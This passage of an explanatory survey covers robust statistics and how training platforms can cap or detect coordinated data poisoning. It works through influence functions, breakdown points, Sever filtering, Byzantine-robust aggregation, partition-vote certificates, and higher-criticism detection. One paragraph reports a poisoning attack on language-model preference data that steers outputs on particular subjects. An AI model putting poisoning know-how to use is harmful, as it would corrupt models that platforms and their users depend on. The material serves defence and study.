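# Robust statistics and the detection of coordinated data in training sets

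## The question and the statistics it rests on

Robust statistics is the study of estimation when part of the data is bad. Statisticians developed its basic tools in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly to handle errors such as misread instruments and misplaced decimal points. The tools are now also used in machine learning. Companies train models on records from very large numbers of people, and some of those people may coordinate to alter what they submit.

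Suppose a platform, meaning whoever collects the records and trains the model, holds one million records. One hundred of them come from people who agreed beforehand on how to alter their data. These people, called a coordinated group, might be drivers protesting a pay formula or sellers inflating their own ratings; the mathematics doesn't depend on the motive. The records the group changes or adds are called altered records. The group's share of the data, α, is 100 out of 1,000,000, or 0.0001. How large must α be for the group to shift the model, and can the platform find the altered records?

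### Limiting, detecting and identifying

A platform worried about the 100 records could do any of three things. It could limit the group's influence by training in a way that lets a small minority of records change the model only slightly. It could try to determine whether the dataset contains any altered records, which is called detection. Or it could try to determine which records or submitters belong to the group, which is called identification.

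Success at one of these often comes with failure at another. A platform that summarises ratings by their median, the middle value in sorted order, limits the effect of 100 strange ratings but doesn't learn whether a group exists. A platform can also detect a group without identifying its records. Suppose an unusual phrase normally turns up in about 50 records per million, and this year it turns up in 150. If people write independently of one another, chance moves such a count by about 7 either way, so the platform can be nearly certain that something happened. But roughly 50 of the 150 records would have appeared anyway, and the count doesn't show which. A platform that correctly identifies the altered records has also detected them, but identification doesn't by itself limit their effect. If the platform finds the 100 records after training, the model already reflects them, and someone still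 has to retrain or repair it.

The statistician Frank Hampel, in *Robust Estimation* (1973), similarly divided gross errors into clear outliers and "hidden contamination", which he thought was usually impossible even to detect. He listed bounding the influence of hidden contamination among the aims of the field. He also listed isolating the clear outliers for separate treatment, but added "if desired".

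In practice the tasks overlap. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (*Annals of Statistics*, 2009) describes the general strategy behind most robust methods as identifying the outlying cases and then giving them less weight. The crude version removes the outliers and then computes an ordinary average. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, gives two reasons to distrust it: outliers are hard to recognise without a robust estimate to measure them against, and several outliers may "mask" one another, so that the cleaning step rejects none of them. Masking happens because a cluster of bad values pulls the average towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, the usual unit for measuring how far out a value lies.

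A group of 100 people acting alike would be too small to rely on masking. A cluster with share α can lie at most √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations from the overall average, however extreme its values. It therefore needs a tenth of the data to be sure of masking itself from a rule that discards everything beyond three standard deviations. At α = 0.0001, the limit is about 100 standard deviations, so a cluster far from the rest of the data would be conspicuous. A group this small has to stay hidden by keeping its records close to everyone else's.

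### The contamination model

Robust statistics has a standard description of partly bad data. Let F be the base distribution, the one the data would have had if nobody had coordinated. The platform's records then follow the mixture

(1 − α)F + αH

where H may be any distribution at all. Many papers write ε for α. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of the 1964 paper that gave the model its usual name, used it for normal distributions with some contamination mixed in.

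H can put every altered record at an absurd value, which is the worst case for an average. H can also be very close to F, or identical to it, and then there is little or nothing to find. α limits the number of altered records but not the size of each alteration. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) studies the reverse case, in which an attacker can alter every record but the total amount of change is limited. That case fits an intruder in the database better than a group of users, who control only their own records.

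It also matters whether the group adds records or replaces them. Under Huber's mixture, the group in effect adds bad records to an otherwise intact sample. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) concentrates on a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces any fraction α of it with arbitrary points. Replacement also removes good records, so it can shift the median about twice as far. Adding a high value shifts the middle by half a place in the sorted order, while replacing a low value with a high one shifts it by a full place.

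The 100 people in the example fall somewhere between the two descriptions. They may replace records they would otherwise have submitted honestly, but they cannot see the other 999,900 records or choose which of those to overwrite. A guarantee that holds against the stronger adversary therefore covers them too, and is probably stronger than needed.

Both versions also contain a claim about the people outside the group, and it is easy to overlook. The unaltered records are supposed to be separate random draws from F. This independence assumption is what makes random errors cancel. Kamath gives the standard guarantee for the median of normally distributed data with variance 1: if α is below one third, then with probability at least 95 percent the error is at most a constant times

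1/√n + α

where n is the number of records. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and it shrinks as the platform collects more data, provided the draws really are independent. If unaltered records copy one another, a million of them may carry the information of far fewer. The second term is the price of contamination. More data does not reduce it if the group keeps the same share.

Real datasets contain a lot of accidental contamination. In a 1973 survey, Hampel collected error rates from industrial measurements, hospital records and seismograph readings, and concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values was typical. Those figures are half a century old and come from data mostly recorded by hand, so they may not apply to a platform's logs. If they did, the million records would contain 50,000 to 100,000 ordinary errors alongside the 100 altered records, and a filter that flags odd records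 would mostly flag the ordinary errors.

### The influence function

How much does one record matter? The answer depends on the estimator, the rule that turns data into a number. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function whose input is an entire distribution, and studied what is essentially its first derivative. Write T(F) for the value that the rule gives on the distribution F, and δₓ for a distribution with all its weight on the single point x. The influence function is

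IF(x; T, F) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

The influence at a point x is how far the estimate shifts when a tiny share t of the data is moved to x, divided by t. A small group that makes up a share α of the data, with all its records at x, therefore shifts the estimate by roughly α times the influence at x.

For the mean the calculation takes one line. If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx, which differs from μ by t(x − μ). Dividing by t leaves

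IF = x − μ

This grows without limit as x moves away from μ, so whoever writes a single record can make its influence as large as they want.

The median behaves differently. Put the share t at a point x above the median m. The remaining 1 − t of the data now has to supply the whole lower half, so the new median lies where F reaches 1/(2(1 − t)), which for small t is about 1/2 + t/2. The median must therefore move past an extra t/2 of the base distribution. If f(m) is the density there, meaning how thickly the data lie around m, the distance is about t/(2f(m)). For x below m the same shift happens downwards, so

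IF = ±1/(2f(m))

A standard normal distribution has a density of about 0.399 at its centre, which gives an influence of about 1.25 in size. The only thing about x that matters is which side of the median it lies on, so a record at 3 and a record at 3 million have exactly the same effect.

In exchange for this protection, the median is less precise than the mean on clean normal data. Most records in such data lie within 1.25 standard deviations of the centre, and each of these moves the median more than it moves the mean. By Loh's formula, the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so a platform would need about 57 percent more records to get the same precision. Huber's 1964 estimators fall between the mean and the median. They treat records near the centre as the mean does and cap the influence of distant ones.

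### The breakdown point

A derivative describes small changes, and a group may not be small. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that he had always wanted some indication of how far from the base distribution the linear approximation could be trusted. In his 1968 thesis he supplied one, the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber defined it for finite samples as the smallest fraction m/n at which replacing m of the n records with arbitrary values can shift the estimate infinitely far.

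A list of five numbers illustrates both ideas. The values 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 have mean 4 and median 4. Changing the 6 to 600 raises the mean to 122.8, and changing it to 6,000 raises the mean to 1,202.8, but the median stays at 4 in both cases. Each unit added to the altered value adds a fifth of a unit to the mean, without limit, so the mean's influence function is unbounded. The mean also breaks down with just one bad value out of five, because that value can move it arbitrarily far.

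The median holds out longer, even if the changes start with the lowest values, which is the most damaging choice:

| Values changed to 600 | Sorted list | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| one | 3, 4, 5, 6, 600 | 123.6 | 5 |
| two | 4, 5, 6, 600, 600 | 243 | 6 |
| three | 5, 6, 600, 600, 600 | 362.2 | 600 |

The median stays within the range of the original numbers when one or two values are bad, but three bad values occupy the middle position, so the median moves with them.

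In a large dataset, the breakdown point is one half for the median and 0 for the mean. Conventions differ slightly. Loh counts the largest share that leaves the estimate bounded, which for the mean is exactly 0, whereas *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives 1/(N + 1) for a sample of N. The difference is negligible with a million records. One record is enough to ruin a mean, and the group in the example has 100. Identifying only some of the altered records is therefore a poor defence for a platform that relies on a plain average of unbounded values. Even if it deleted 99 of the 100, the remaining one could still make the average worthless.

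One half is the highest breakdown point an estimator can have, provided that adding some amount to every record raises the estimate by the same amount. Statisticians impose this condition to exclude useless rules, such as one that never breaks down because it ignores the data and always returns 7. To see why the limit is one half, suppose half the data form one cluster and the other half form an identical cluster a million units away. Either cluster could be the genuine one, and no calculation on the data alone can determine which.

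The influence function and the breakdown point are most useful together. By Hampel's rule of thumb, extrapolation from the influence function is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, it is therefore very accurate when up to about 12 percent of the data is contaminated, far more than a share of 0.0001 (0.01 percent). The mean has no such range in the worst case.

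The breakdown point is also a blunt measure, because it registers only infinite changes in an estimate. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call it very pessimistic by construction and instead ask how many records somebody must change to move an estimate by a prescribed amount. That is closer to what a platform needs to know, because sellers may want to raise their ratings by only half a star, and a rating between one and five stars cannot become infinite.

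### Training as a kind of averaging

Means and medians of single numbers are closely connected to model training, which also relies on averages. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each record, a loss function measures how badly the current parameters fit, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to improve or worsen that fit. Training averages the gradients over many records, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the fit, and repeats. Each record thus contributes one term to an average, and the group's 100 records carry a combined weight of α. In practice, each step usually averages over a random batch of records. With batches of 1,000, about one batch in ten would contain an altered record.

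Training the simplest models is the same as computing a standard statistic. If the only parameter is a number θ and the loss is the squared distance from θ to each record, training ends at the mean of the records. If the loss is the absolute distance, it ends at the median. The gradient of the squared distance grows with the distance, while the gradient of the absolute distance depends only on which side of θ the record lies.

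Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, give the general result for M-estimators, which are estimators that minimise an average loss. Under mild conditions, a record's influence is its gradient at the fitted parameters, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the base distribution and the loss. In this setting, capping the gradients also caps the influence. Kamath treats estimating a mean as a building block of gradient descent, the training procedure just described.

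The analogy is weaker for large neural networks. Their loss may have many minima, so a small change early in training can affect where training ends up. Each gradient also depends on parameters that earlier altered records have changed. Limiting the effect of altered records on one averaging step therefore does not by itself limit their effect on the finished model.

On what all this means for the platform and its 100 altered records, there are four main positions:

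- A platform can cap a small group's influence by training with methods that no small minority of records can move far, and it never has to find out who belongs to the group.
- Records that shift a model must differ from the rest in some measurable way, so a platform that measures the right thing can detect them.
- A group with a tiny share of all the data can still steer a model, because it can concentrate on rare inputs where few other records compete with its own.
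- Without assumptions about what unaltered data look like, no method can tell altered records from unusual but genuine ones.

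## The case that a group's influence can be capped without finding it

The standard guarantees of robust statistics hold even for the most damaging H in the contamination model, so they cover a group whose members coordinate perfectly. The case for capping a group's influence without finding it therefore depends on how small the guaranteed limit is and what the platform gives up to get it.

### The most a group can move a median

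The influence function describes the median's shift only for small shares, but the same reasoning gives an exact limit for any share below one half. Suppose the unaltered records follow a standard normal distribution, and write Φ(x) for the fraction of that distribution below x. If the group puts all its records above the median, the new median x satisfies

(1 − α)Φ(x) = 1/2

x = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α)))

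For small α, the median shifts by about 1.25α, as the influence function predicts. No other H raises the median further, because once a record lies above the median, moving it higher has no effect. The lemmas on contaminated normal data in *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) likewise place no conditions on H.

| Share α | Greatest shift of the median, in standard deviations |
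|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000125 |
| 0.01 | 0.0127 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 |

Even a group with 40 percent of the data cannot move the median by a full standard deviation. Statisticians call the largest shift that a group of a given size can cause the maximum bias. In *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, Adrover and Ruiz (2025) credit Huber's 1964 paper with showing that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any equivariant estimator of location, meaning one that shifts along with the data.

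For the group of 100 in a million, the limit is 0.000125 standard deviations. If the records were adult heights with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the group could move the median by less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

A platform's median is already uncertain because the records are a random sample. The typical size of this random error, called the standard error, is about 1.25/√n standard deviations. A group with k records can shift the median by up to 1.25k/n standard deviations, which equals the standard error when k = √n, or 1,000 records in a million. The group of 100 therefore moves the median by at most a tenth of a standard error. If its members could overwrite the lowest records instead of only their own, they could double that to a fifth. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the median's squared error as of order 1/n + k²/n²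 for k bad records, where k is below n/5. The second term overtakes the first at the same threshold, k = √n.

The √n threshold becomes a smaller share of the dataset as the dataset grows. If the platform grew to 100 million records and the group kept its share of 0.0001, the group would have 10,000 records and could move the median by one standard error. The shift would still be 0.000125 standard deviations, but it would be more noticeable because the platform's estimate would be ten times as precise.

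All of this assumes that records are dense around the median, which may not be true of reviews of a divisive product. Suppose 499,950 people give it one star, 499,950 give it five, and the remaining 100 reviews belong to the group. If the group switches its votes from one to five, the median also moves from one to five, but the mean rises by only 0.0004 stars because each rating must be between one and five. Limiting the range of each record therefore also caps a group's influence, and in this dataset it works far better than using the median.

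### Measuring the limit on a particular dataset

A platform can calculate the limit from the records it holds, without guessing about density. Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of records that must be changed to produce a chosen shift η. Their m-sensitivity is the largest shift that changing m records can cause.

Take nine delivery times, in minutes: 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 19, 20, 22 and 30. The median is 15.

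| Records changed (m) | Highest median possible | Lowest median possible | m-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | infinite |

The threshold breakdown point is 2/9 for a shift of 5 minutes and 3/9 for a shift of 6 minutes. As η grows without limit, it rises to the ordinary breakdown point, 5/9. The first altered record has a large effect because the data have a gap between 15 and 19, which no formula based on a normal distribution would have shown.

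Counting along the sorted list gives the largest shift that m records can cause in a median. Ke and Avella Medina also give an exact formula for this shift in a wide class of estimators that minimise a convex loss, including Huber's. Each record pushes the estimate up or down with a force that depends on its distance from the estimate, and at the fitted value these pushes sum to zero. The greatest upward shift comes from replacing the m lowest records with ones that push upward as strongly as the loss allows, then raising the estimate until the pushes balance again. Finding it requires searching over one number instead of every possible subset.

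As the dataset grows with m/n fixed, the m-sensitivity converges to the population's maximum bias, so on a large normal sample it agrees with the kind of calculation above. Ke and Avella Medina also apply it to a small trial of calcium and blood pressure in 21 men, using robust estimates. The original data don't show a significant effect at the 5 percent level, but changing one man's record can produce one. Changing a single record can't produce an effect that is significant at the 0.1 percent level.

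Broderick, Giordano and Meager found similar fragility in much larger datasets, where the analysts had mostly used ordinary methods. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), they asked how much a published estimate changes if somebody drops a small fraction of the records. Checking every subset of 4 records out of 400 would take more than 33 years at one second per analysis, so they instead calculate how fast the estimate changes as each record's weight falls. They then sort the records by that rate, drop the most influential and rerun the analysis once. The rerun proves that dropping that many records can change the estimate by at least the amount observed.

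In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1 percent of the sample changed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results held up when the researchers removed 5 or even 10 percent of the sample.

Standard errors don't measure this sensitivity. The mean of a million normally distributed records has a standard error of 0.001 standard deviations, but dropping the highest 1 percent of records lowers the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations, or 27 standard errors. More data would shrink the standard error but not the 0.027. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations would therefore be highly significant, yet dropping those records would change its sign. Broderick and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to effects that are small compared with the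 noise in individual records, and find that it can arise without outliers and with a correct model. In one study of cash transfers, trimming extreme outcomes didn't necessarily reduce the sensitivity.

These results support the robust statisticians' case by showing how little protection ordinary regression offers, and a group that can alter records has more power than one that can only drop them. But they also show that a cap on a group's influence over the estimate protects a conclusion only if the conclusion doesn't depend on differences smaller than the cap. Dropping the 100 highest of a million normal records would lower the mean by about 0.0004 standard deviations, which matters to a platform only if it bases decisions on differences that small.

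### Many dimensions at once

Training a model involves averaging long lists of numbers, because the model has many parameters. The obvious way to extend the median to lists is to take it separately for each number, or coordinate. If there are d coordinates, a group whose records are extreme in all of them can move each median by about 1.25α standard deviations. By Pythagoras, the total distance moved is about 1.25α√d. With 10,000 coordinates, a group with 1 percent of the data can move the estimate by about 1.27 standard deviations, a hundred times the limit for a single number.

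Discarding outliers before averaging doesn't stop a group from moving the mean. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary record from a standard normal distribution lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, because small deviations in every coordinate add up. An altered record at distance 100 therefore looks no more extreme than an ordinary one. If the group controls a fraction α of the records and places them all at that distance in the same direction, it moves the mean by 100α, which is one standard deviation at α = 0.01.

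*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that altered records pointing in random directions hardly matter, because they mostly cancel. Only a "conspiracy" of records that all err in roughly the same direction can move the mean far, and it also increases the variance in that direction. To move the mean by δ, a share α of the records must lie on average δ/α from the centre along some line, which adds about α(δ/α)² = δ²/α to the variance along that line. In the example just given, where δ = 1 and α = 0.01, the addition is 1/0.01 = 100, while unaltered records have a variance of 1.

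The filtering algorithm built on this idea assumes that the platform knows roughly what the variance of honest data should be. It works as follows:

1. Remove records that are absurdly far from the centre.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining records vary most. This is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of all coordinates.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would show, stop and return the ordinary mean.
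4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are more records than honest data could supply, and remove the records beyond it.
5. Return to step 2.

In the version for normal data, at least two thirds of the records removed in each pass are altered, provided the sample is large enough. The platform would therefore lose at most 50 honest records in removing 100 altered ones. By design, the algorithm may also leave many altered records in place. If the largest variance when the algorithm stops exceeds the expected value by λ, the remaining error from contamination is at most a constant times √(αλ), plus a term that depends on how well behaved the honest data are. With α = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, √(αλ) is about 0.003. One method for detecting altered records uses the same variance calculation, but here the platform needs only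 the mean.

The guarantee depends heavily on how the honest data are distributed. The rates below, from Diakonikolas and Kane, leave out constant factors and assume unlimited data. Errors are in standard deviations.

| Assumption about honest data | Method | Error | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | best possible | α | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | filtering | α√log(1/α) | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
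| Only a limit on the variance in every direction | filtering | √α | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Normal, 10,000 coordinates | coordinatewise median | α√d | 1 | 0.01 |

Neither filtering rate contains d, and each is the best any method can achieve in its case, up to a constant. For strictly normal data, a more elaborate filter removes the logarithm if the group can only add records.

Under the weaker assumption, suppose α = 0.0001 and one honest record in 10,000 lies 100 standard deviations from the mean. Those records add only 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the variance, so a limit on the variance permits them, yet they move the true mean by 0.01. No calculation can distinguish real customers with enormous orders from the coordinated group. The best possible error is therefore about 0.01, a hundred times worse than for normal data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*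 (2025) also covers data without a finite variance. If only moments up to order 1 + r exist, the rate is α^(r/(1+r)), which is about 0.05 for r = 1/2 and the same α.

Before 2016, statisticians had no practical method with rates like these. An older estimator, Tukey's median, achieves the best rate for normal data, but no known method computes it exactly in practical time when there are many coordinates. Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors gave one of the first fast algorithms in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), but it needed impractically many records. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) then proved nearly tight bounds on the number required and extended the filter to less well-behaved data.

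The analysis still requires a large number of records, about d/α² for data with light tails. With 10,000 coordinates and α = 0.0001, that is a trillion. A platform with a million records and the same number of coordinates has an ordinary sampling error of about √(d/n) = 0.1, far larger than the contamination errors in the table for so small a group. Filtering helps mainly when the group is bigger or when its records could otherwise be extreme.

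### Capping influence during training

Training repeatedly averages gradients, so a platform can replace that average with a robust one. Much of the research concerns training spread over many devices or contributors, each of which sends a gradient computed from its own records. Researchers call contributors who may send anything "Byzantine".

The simplest rules work on one parameter at a time. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the coordinatewise median as the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean as the average of what remains after discarding a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values. Krum, a rule from 2017, instead keeps the single submitted gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. This protects against a minority of wild submissions but loses most of the benefit of averaging over everyone else.

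*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) works out error rates for the coordinatewise rules. If K devices hold n records each and a share α of the devices is bad, the trimmed mean has an error of order

α/√n + 1/√(nK)

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is smaller than α because each honest gradient is already an average of n records, so honest gradients lie close together. The median has an extra term of 1/n but needs weaker assumptions about the data.

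Suppose the million records are stored on 10,000 phones with 100 records each. If all 100 altered records are on one phone, α is 0.0001 and the first term is 0.00001, a hundredth of the sampling error. If they are on 100 different phones, α rises to 0.01 and the first term to 0.001, equal to the sampling error. The second figure is pessimistic because it treats a phone with one altered record out of 100 as completely hostile. The formula also assumes that honest contributors draw their records from the same distribution, but on most platforms people's data differ, and robust rules do worse when that happens.

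*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that these rates require gradients with light tails or limited skewness in every coordinate. If the platform can assume only that the variance in each direction is at most σ², coordinatewise rules have an error of σ√(αd), where d is the number of parameters, while the best possible error is σ√α. For a model with a million parameters, the coordinatewise error is 1,000 times larger.

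Sever applies the filtering idea to training and so avoids this factor. The platform trains a model in the usual way, computes each record's gradient at the fitted parameters, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes records with unusually large components in that direction, retrains, and repeats until nothing stands out. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, tested it on two datasets:

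| Task | Corrupted records | Test error with Sever | Test error with other methods | Test error with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam classification | 1% | 7.4% | 13.4% to 20.5% | 3% |
| Drug design (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 | 1.23 |

Sever performed better than every alternative, but corrupting 1 percent of the spam data still more than doubled the error. That is a hundred times the share held by the group of 100 in the example, so the experiment is a much harsher test.

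Many platforms already use a simpler cap, gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than some limit C to length C. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, notes that this essentially amounts to replacing the loss with Huber's. Clipping limits the damage at each step. If 100 of a million records change, the average of the clipped gradients moves by at most 2C × 0.0001, or 0.0002C. Differentially private training also adds random noise to the clipped gradients, and the combination provides a formal guarantee.

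Over 10,000 steps that all push the same way, the group's allowances add up to 2C times the step size, which is the length of two full steps. The finished model may shift by less or more than that, because the gradients of the other 999,900 records respond to the push and may cancel or amplify it. Werner's simulations favour robust losses for training neural networks, and they rest on a distinction between false answers and extreme inputs. A loss with a bounded gradient can deal with false answers attached to ordinary inputs, but extreme inputs have more leverage on the parameters, and controlling them takes a loss that ignores very distant records.

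### Models that vote

Another approach treats training as a black box, so it doesn't need to follow a group's effect through thousands of steps. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each record to a part using only the record's own content. One added record therefore affects only one model, however that model was trained.

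Suppose a platform splits its million records into 1,000 equal parts, trains one model on each, and uses the models to classify a review by majority vote. Say 620 vote "genuine" and 380 vote "fake". In the worst case, each record that a group adds switches one model's vote from "genuine" to "fake". After 119 added records, "genuine" still wins by 501 to 499. One more produces a tie, which a fixed rule decides. The platform can thus certify this prediction against 119 added records, so a group that adds 100 cannot change it.

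Replacing a record can affect two parts, because the honest version disappears from one and the altered version appears in another. So 100 replacements can affect 200 models, and the vote could become 420 to 580. To withstand 100 replacements, the answer would need at least 701 of the 1,000 votes, or 700 if it wins ties.

Unlike the guarantees for means and gradients, the certificate requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data, so it holds even if honest records are dependent or heavy-tailed. It does require deterministic training, so that the same part of the data always produces the same model. It guarantees only that the group cannot change the prediction, which may have been wrong to begin with.

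The main drawback is lower accuracy. Even a unanimous vote of k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes, so strong certificates require many models, each trained on little data. The figures below are Levine and Feizi's for three standard image datasets. The certified number is how many records can be added or removed while the predictions for at least half of the test images are guaranteed not to change.

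| Dataset | Training images | Models (k) | Certified changes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
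| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |

The digits in MNIST can be learned from a handful of examples. With 3,000 models, the individual models are right only about half the time, but their vote is right 93 percent of the time. Photographs are harder to learn, and the weakness of the individual models cancels out the benefit of having more of them. Nine changes to a set of 50,000 records correspond to four replaced records, a share of 0.00008, which is slightly below the share of the group in the example.

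The results improve greatly if the group can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, this raises the certified number to 392 labels, at 89 percent accuracy.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on a dataset close in size to the example, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. They used smaller models when they trained more of them. Sixteen models took 2.9 hours to train in total, less than the 5.3 hours for a single large one, but took about eight times as long to classify 50,000 images in small batches. Sixteen models can certify a prediction against at most eight changes. Certifying even a unanimous prediction against 100 added images would take 200 models, each trained on about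 six images per class. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many models a platform can use by dividing the size of its dataset by the number of records one model needs to learn the task. If one model needs 10,000 records, a million records are enough for about 100 models, which can certify a prediction against at most 50 changes.

Later work has improved the bounds. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the parts overlap in a structured way, which raised the fraction of certified predictions by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, without losing accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, extended the method to numerical predictions by taking the median of the models' answers. If 80 of 101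 models value a house at no more than $300,000, a group must capture at least 30 of those 80 to push the median above that figure, because the median stays at or below it as long as 51 models do. Hammoudeh and Lowd also calculated how many altered records each model can withstand, rather than assuming that one is enough to capture it. This let them guarantee the accuracy of up to half of test predictions with 1 percent of the training data corrupted, and up to 30 percent of predictions with 4 percent corrupted.

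*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates exactly how many changed labels a very wide neural network can withstand. It also finds that using a few robust models can give stronger guarantees than splitting the data into many parts. Certification therefore depends less on tiny training sets, though so far this has been shown only for very wide networks and changed labels.

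Data that consist of connections between people are harder to split. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that dividing the labels of a citation network into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20 percent. Letting the models train partly on one another's predictions generally restored it to 70 to 80 percent. But if a group could alter both labels and connections, the method could use only about 10 parts and certified hardly any predictions against even one change.

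For language models, measured protection is much stronger than certified protection. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares a single model with 20 models that choose each word fragment by majority vote. The experimenters altered 10 percent of the preference data, the human judgements used to tune a model's answers, to change what it wrote about particular subjects. For answers about Donald Trump, the attack succeeded 35.7 percent of the time against the single model and 1.49 percent against the vote. For Starbucks, the rate fell from 24.3 to 1.56 percent. No certificate based on counting votes could cover this case, because with a tenth of the data altered, all 20 models would almost certainly receive altered records. The experiment used one existing attack, so it does not show how well the vote would work against a group that planned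 for it.

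## The case that altered records leave a detectable trace

The filtering algorithm works because a small group can move a mean only by placing its records far from the centre. To move the mean of a million records by one standard error, or 0.001 standard deviations, 100 records would have to lie about 10 standard deviations out. A million honest records from a normal distribution would almost certainly include none that far away. By the same reasoning, alterations large enough to matter should be conspicuous. To detect them, a platform needs to know how large they must be before it can notice them and which measurement to check.

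### The detection boundary

Statisticians have an exact answer for a simple version of the problem. Each record is a single number. Honest numbers follow a standard normal distribution, and the group's numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread but a higher mean μ:

(1 − α)N(0, 1) + αN(μ, 1)

This is the contamination model with one particular H. When α is tiny, statisticians call it a sparse mixture. Yuri Ingster worked out the smallest μ at which any test can distinguish the mixture from purely honest data. Donoho and Jin (2004) then showed in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that a simple test reaches Ingster's limit even when α and μ are unknown.

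More obvious tests are bad at detecting the altered records. If the 100 altered records have a mean of 2.1, they raise the overall mean by 0.00021, a fifth of its standard error. About 50 of them lie above 2.1, but so do about 17,900 honest records, and chance moves that count by about 130 either way. The highest record is little help, because honest values reach nearly 5 by chance.

Donoho and Jin's test is called higher criticism, a name that comes from the statistician John Tukey. In his 1976 class notes, Tukey described a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 of them were significant at the 5 percent level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole body of tests by comparing the two counts. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at every level of significance:

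1. For each record, calculate a p-value, the probability that an honest record would be at least as high.
2. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎.
3. For each i up to n/2, compare i/n, the fraction of records that are at least this extreme, with p₍ᵢ₎, the fraction expected from honest data. The difference, in standard deviations, is √n(i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
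4. Take the largest of these scores.

The smallest p-values make the score erratic, so Donoho and Jin recommend leaving out any below 1/n. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations of 125,000 honest records in which the score exceeds 3.3 about 5 percent of the time and exceeds 5 about 0.1 percent of the time. Both thresholds rise very slowly with n.

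To state the limit, write the group's share as α = n^(−β) and its shift as μ = √(2r ln n). A larger β means a rarer group, and a larger r means a bigger shift. Detection is possible if r is greater than

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

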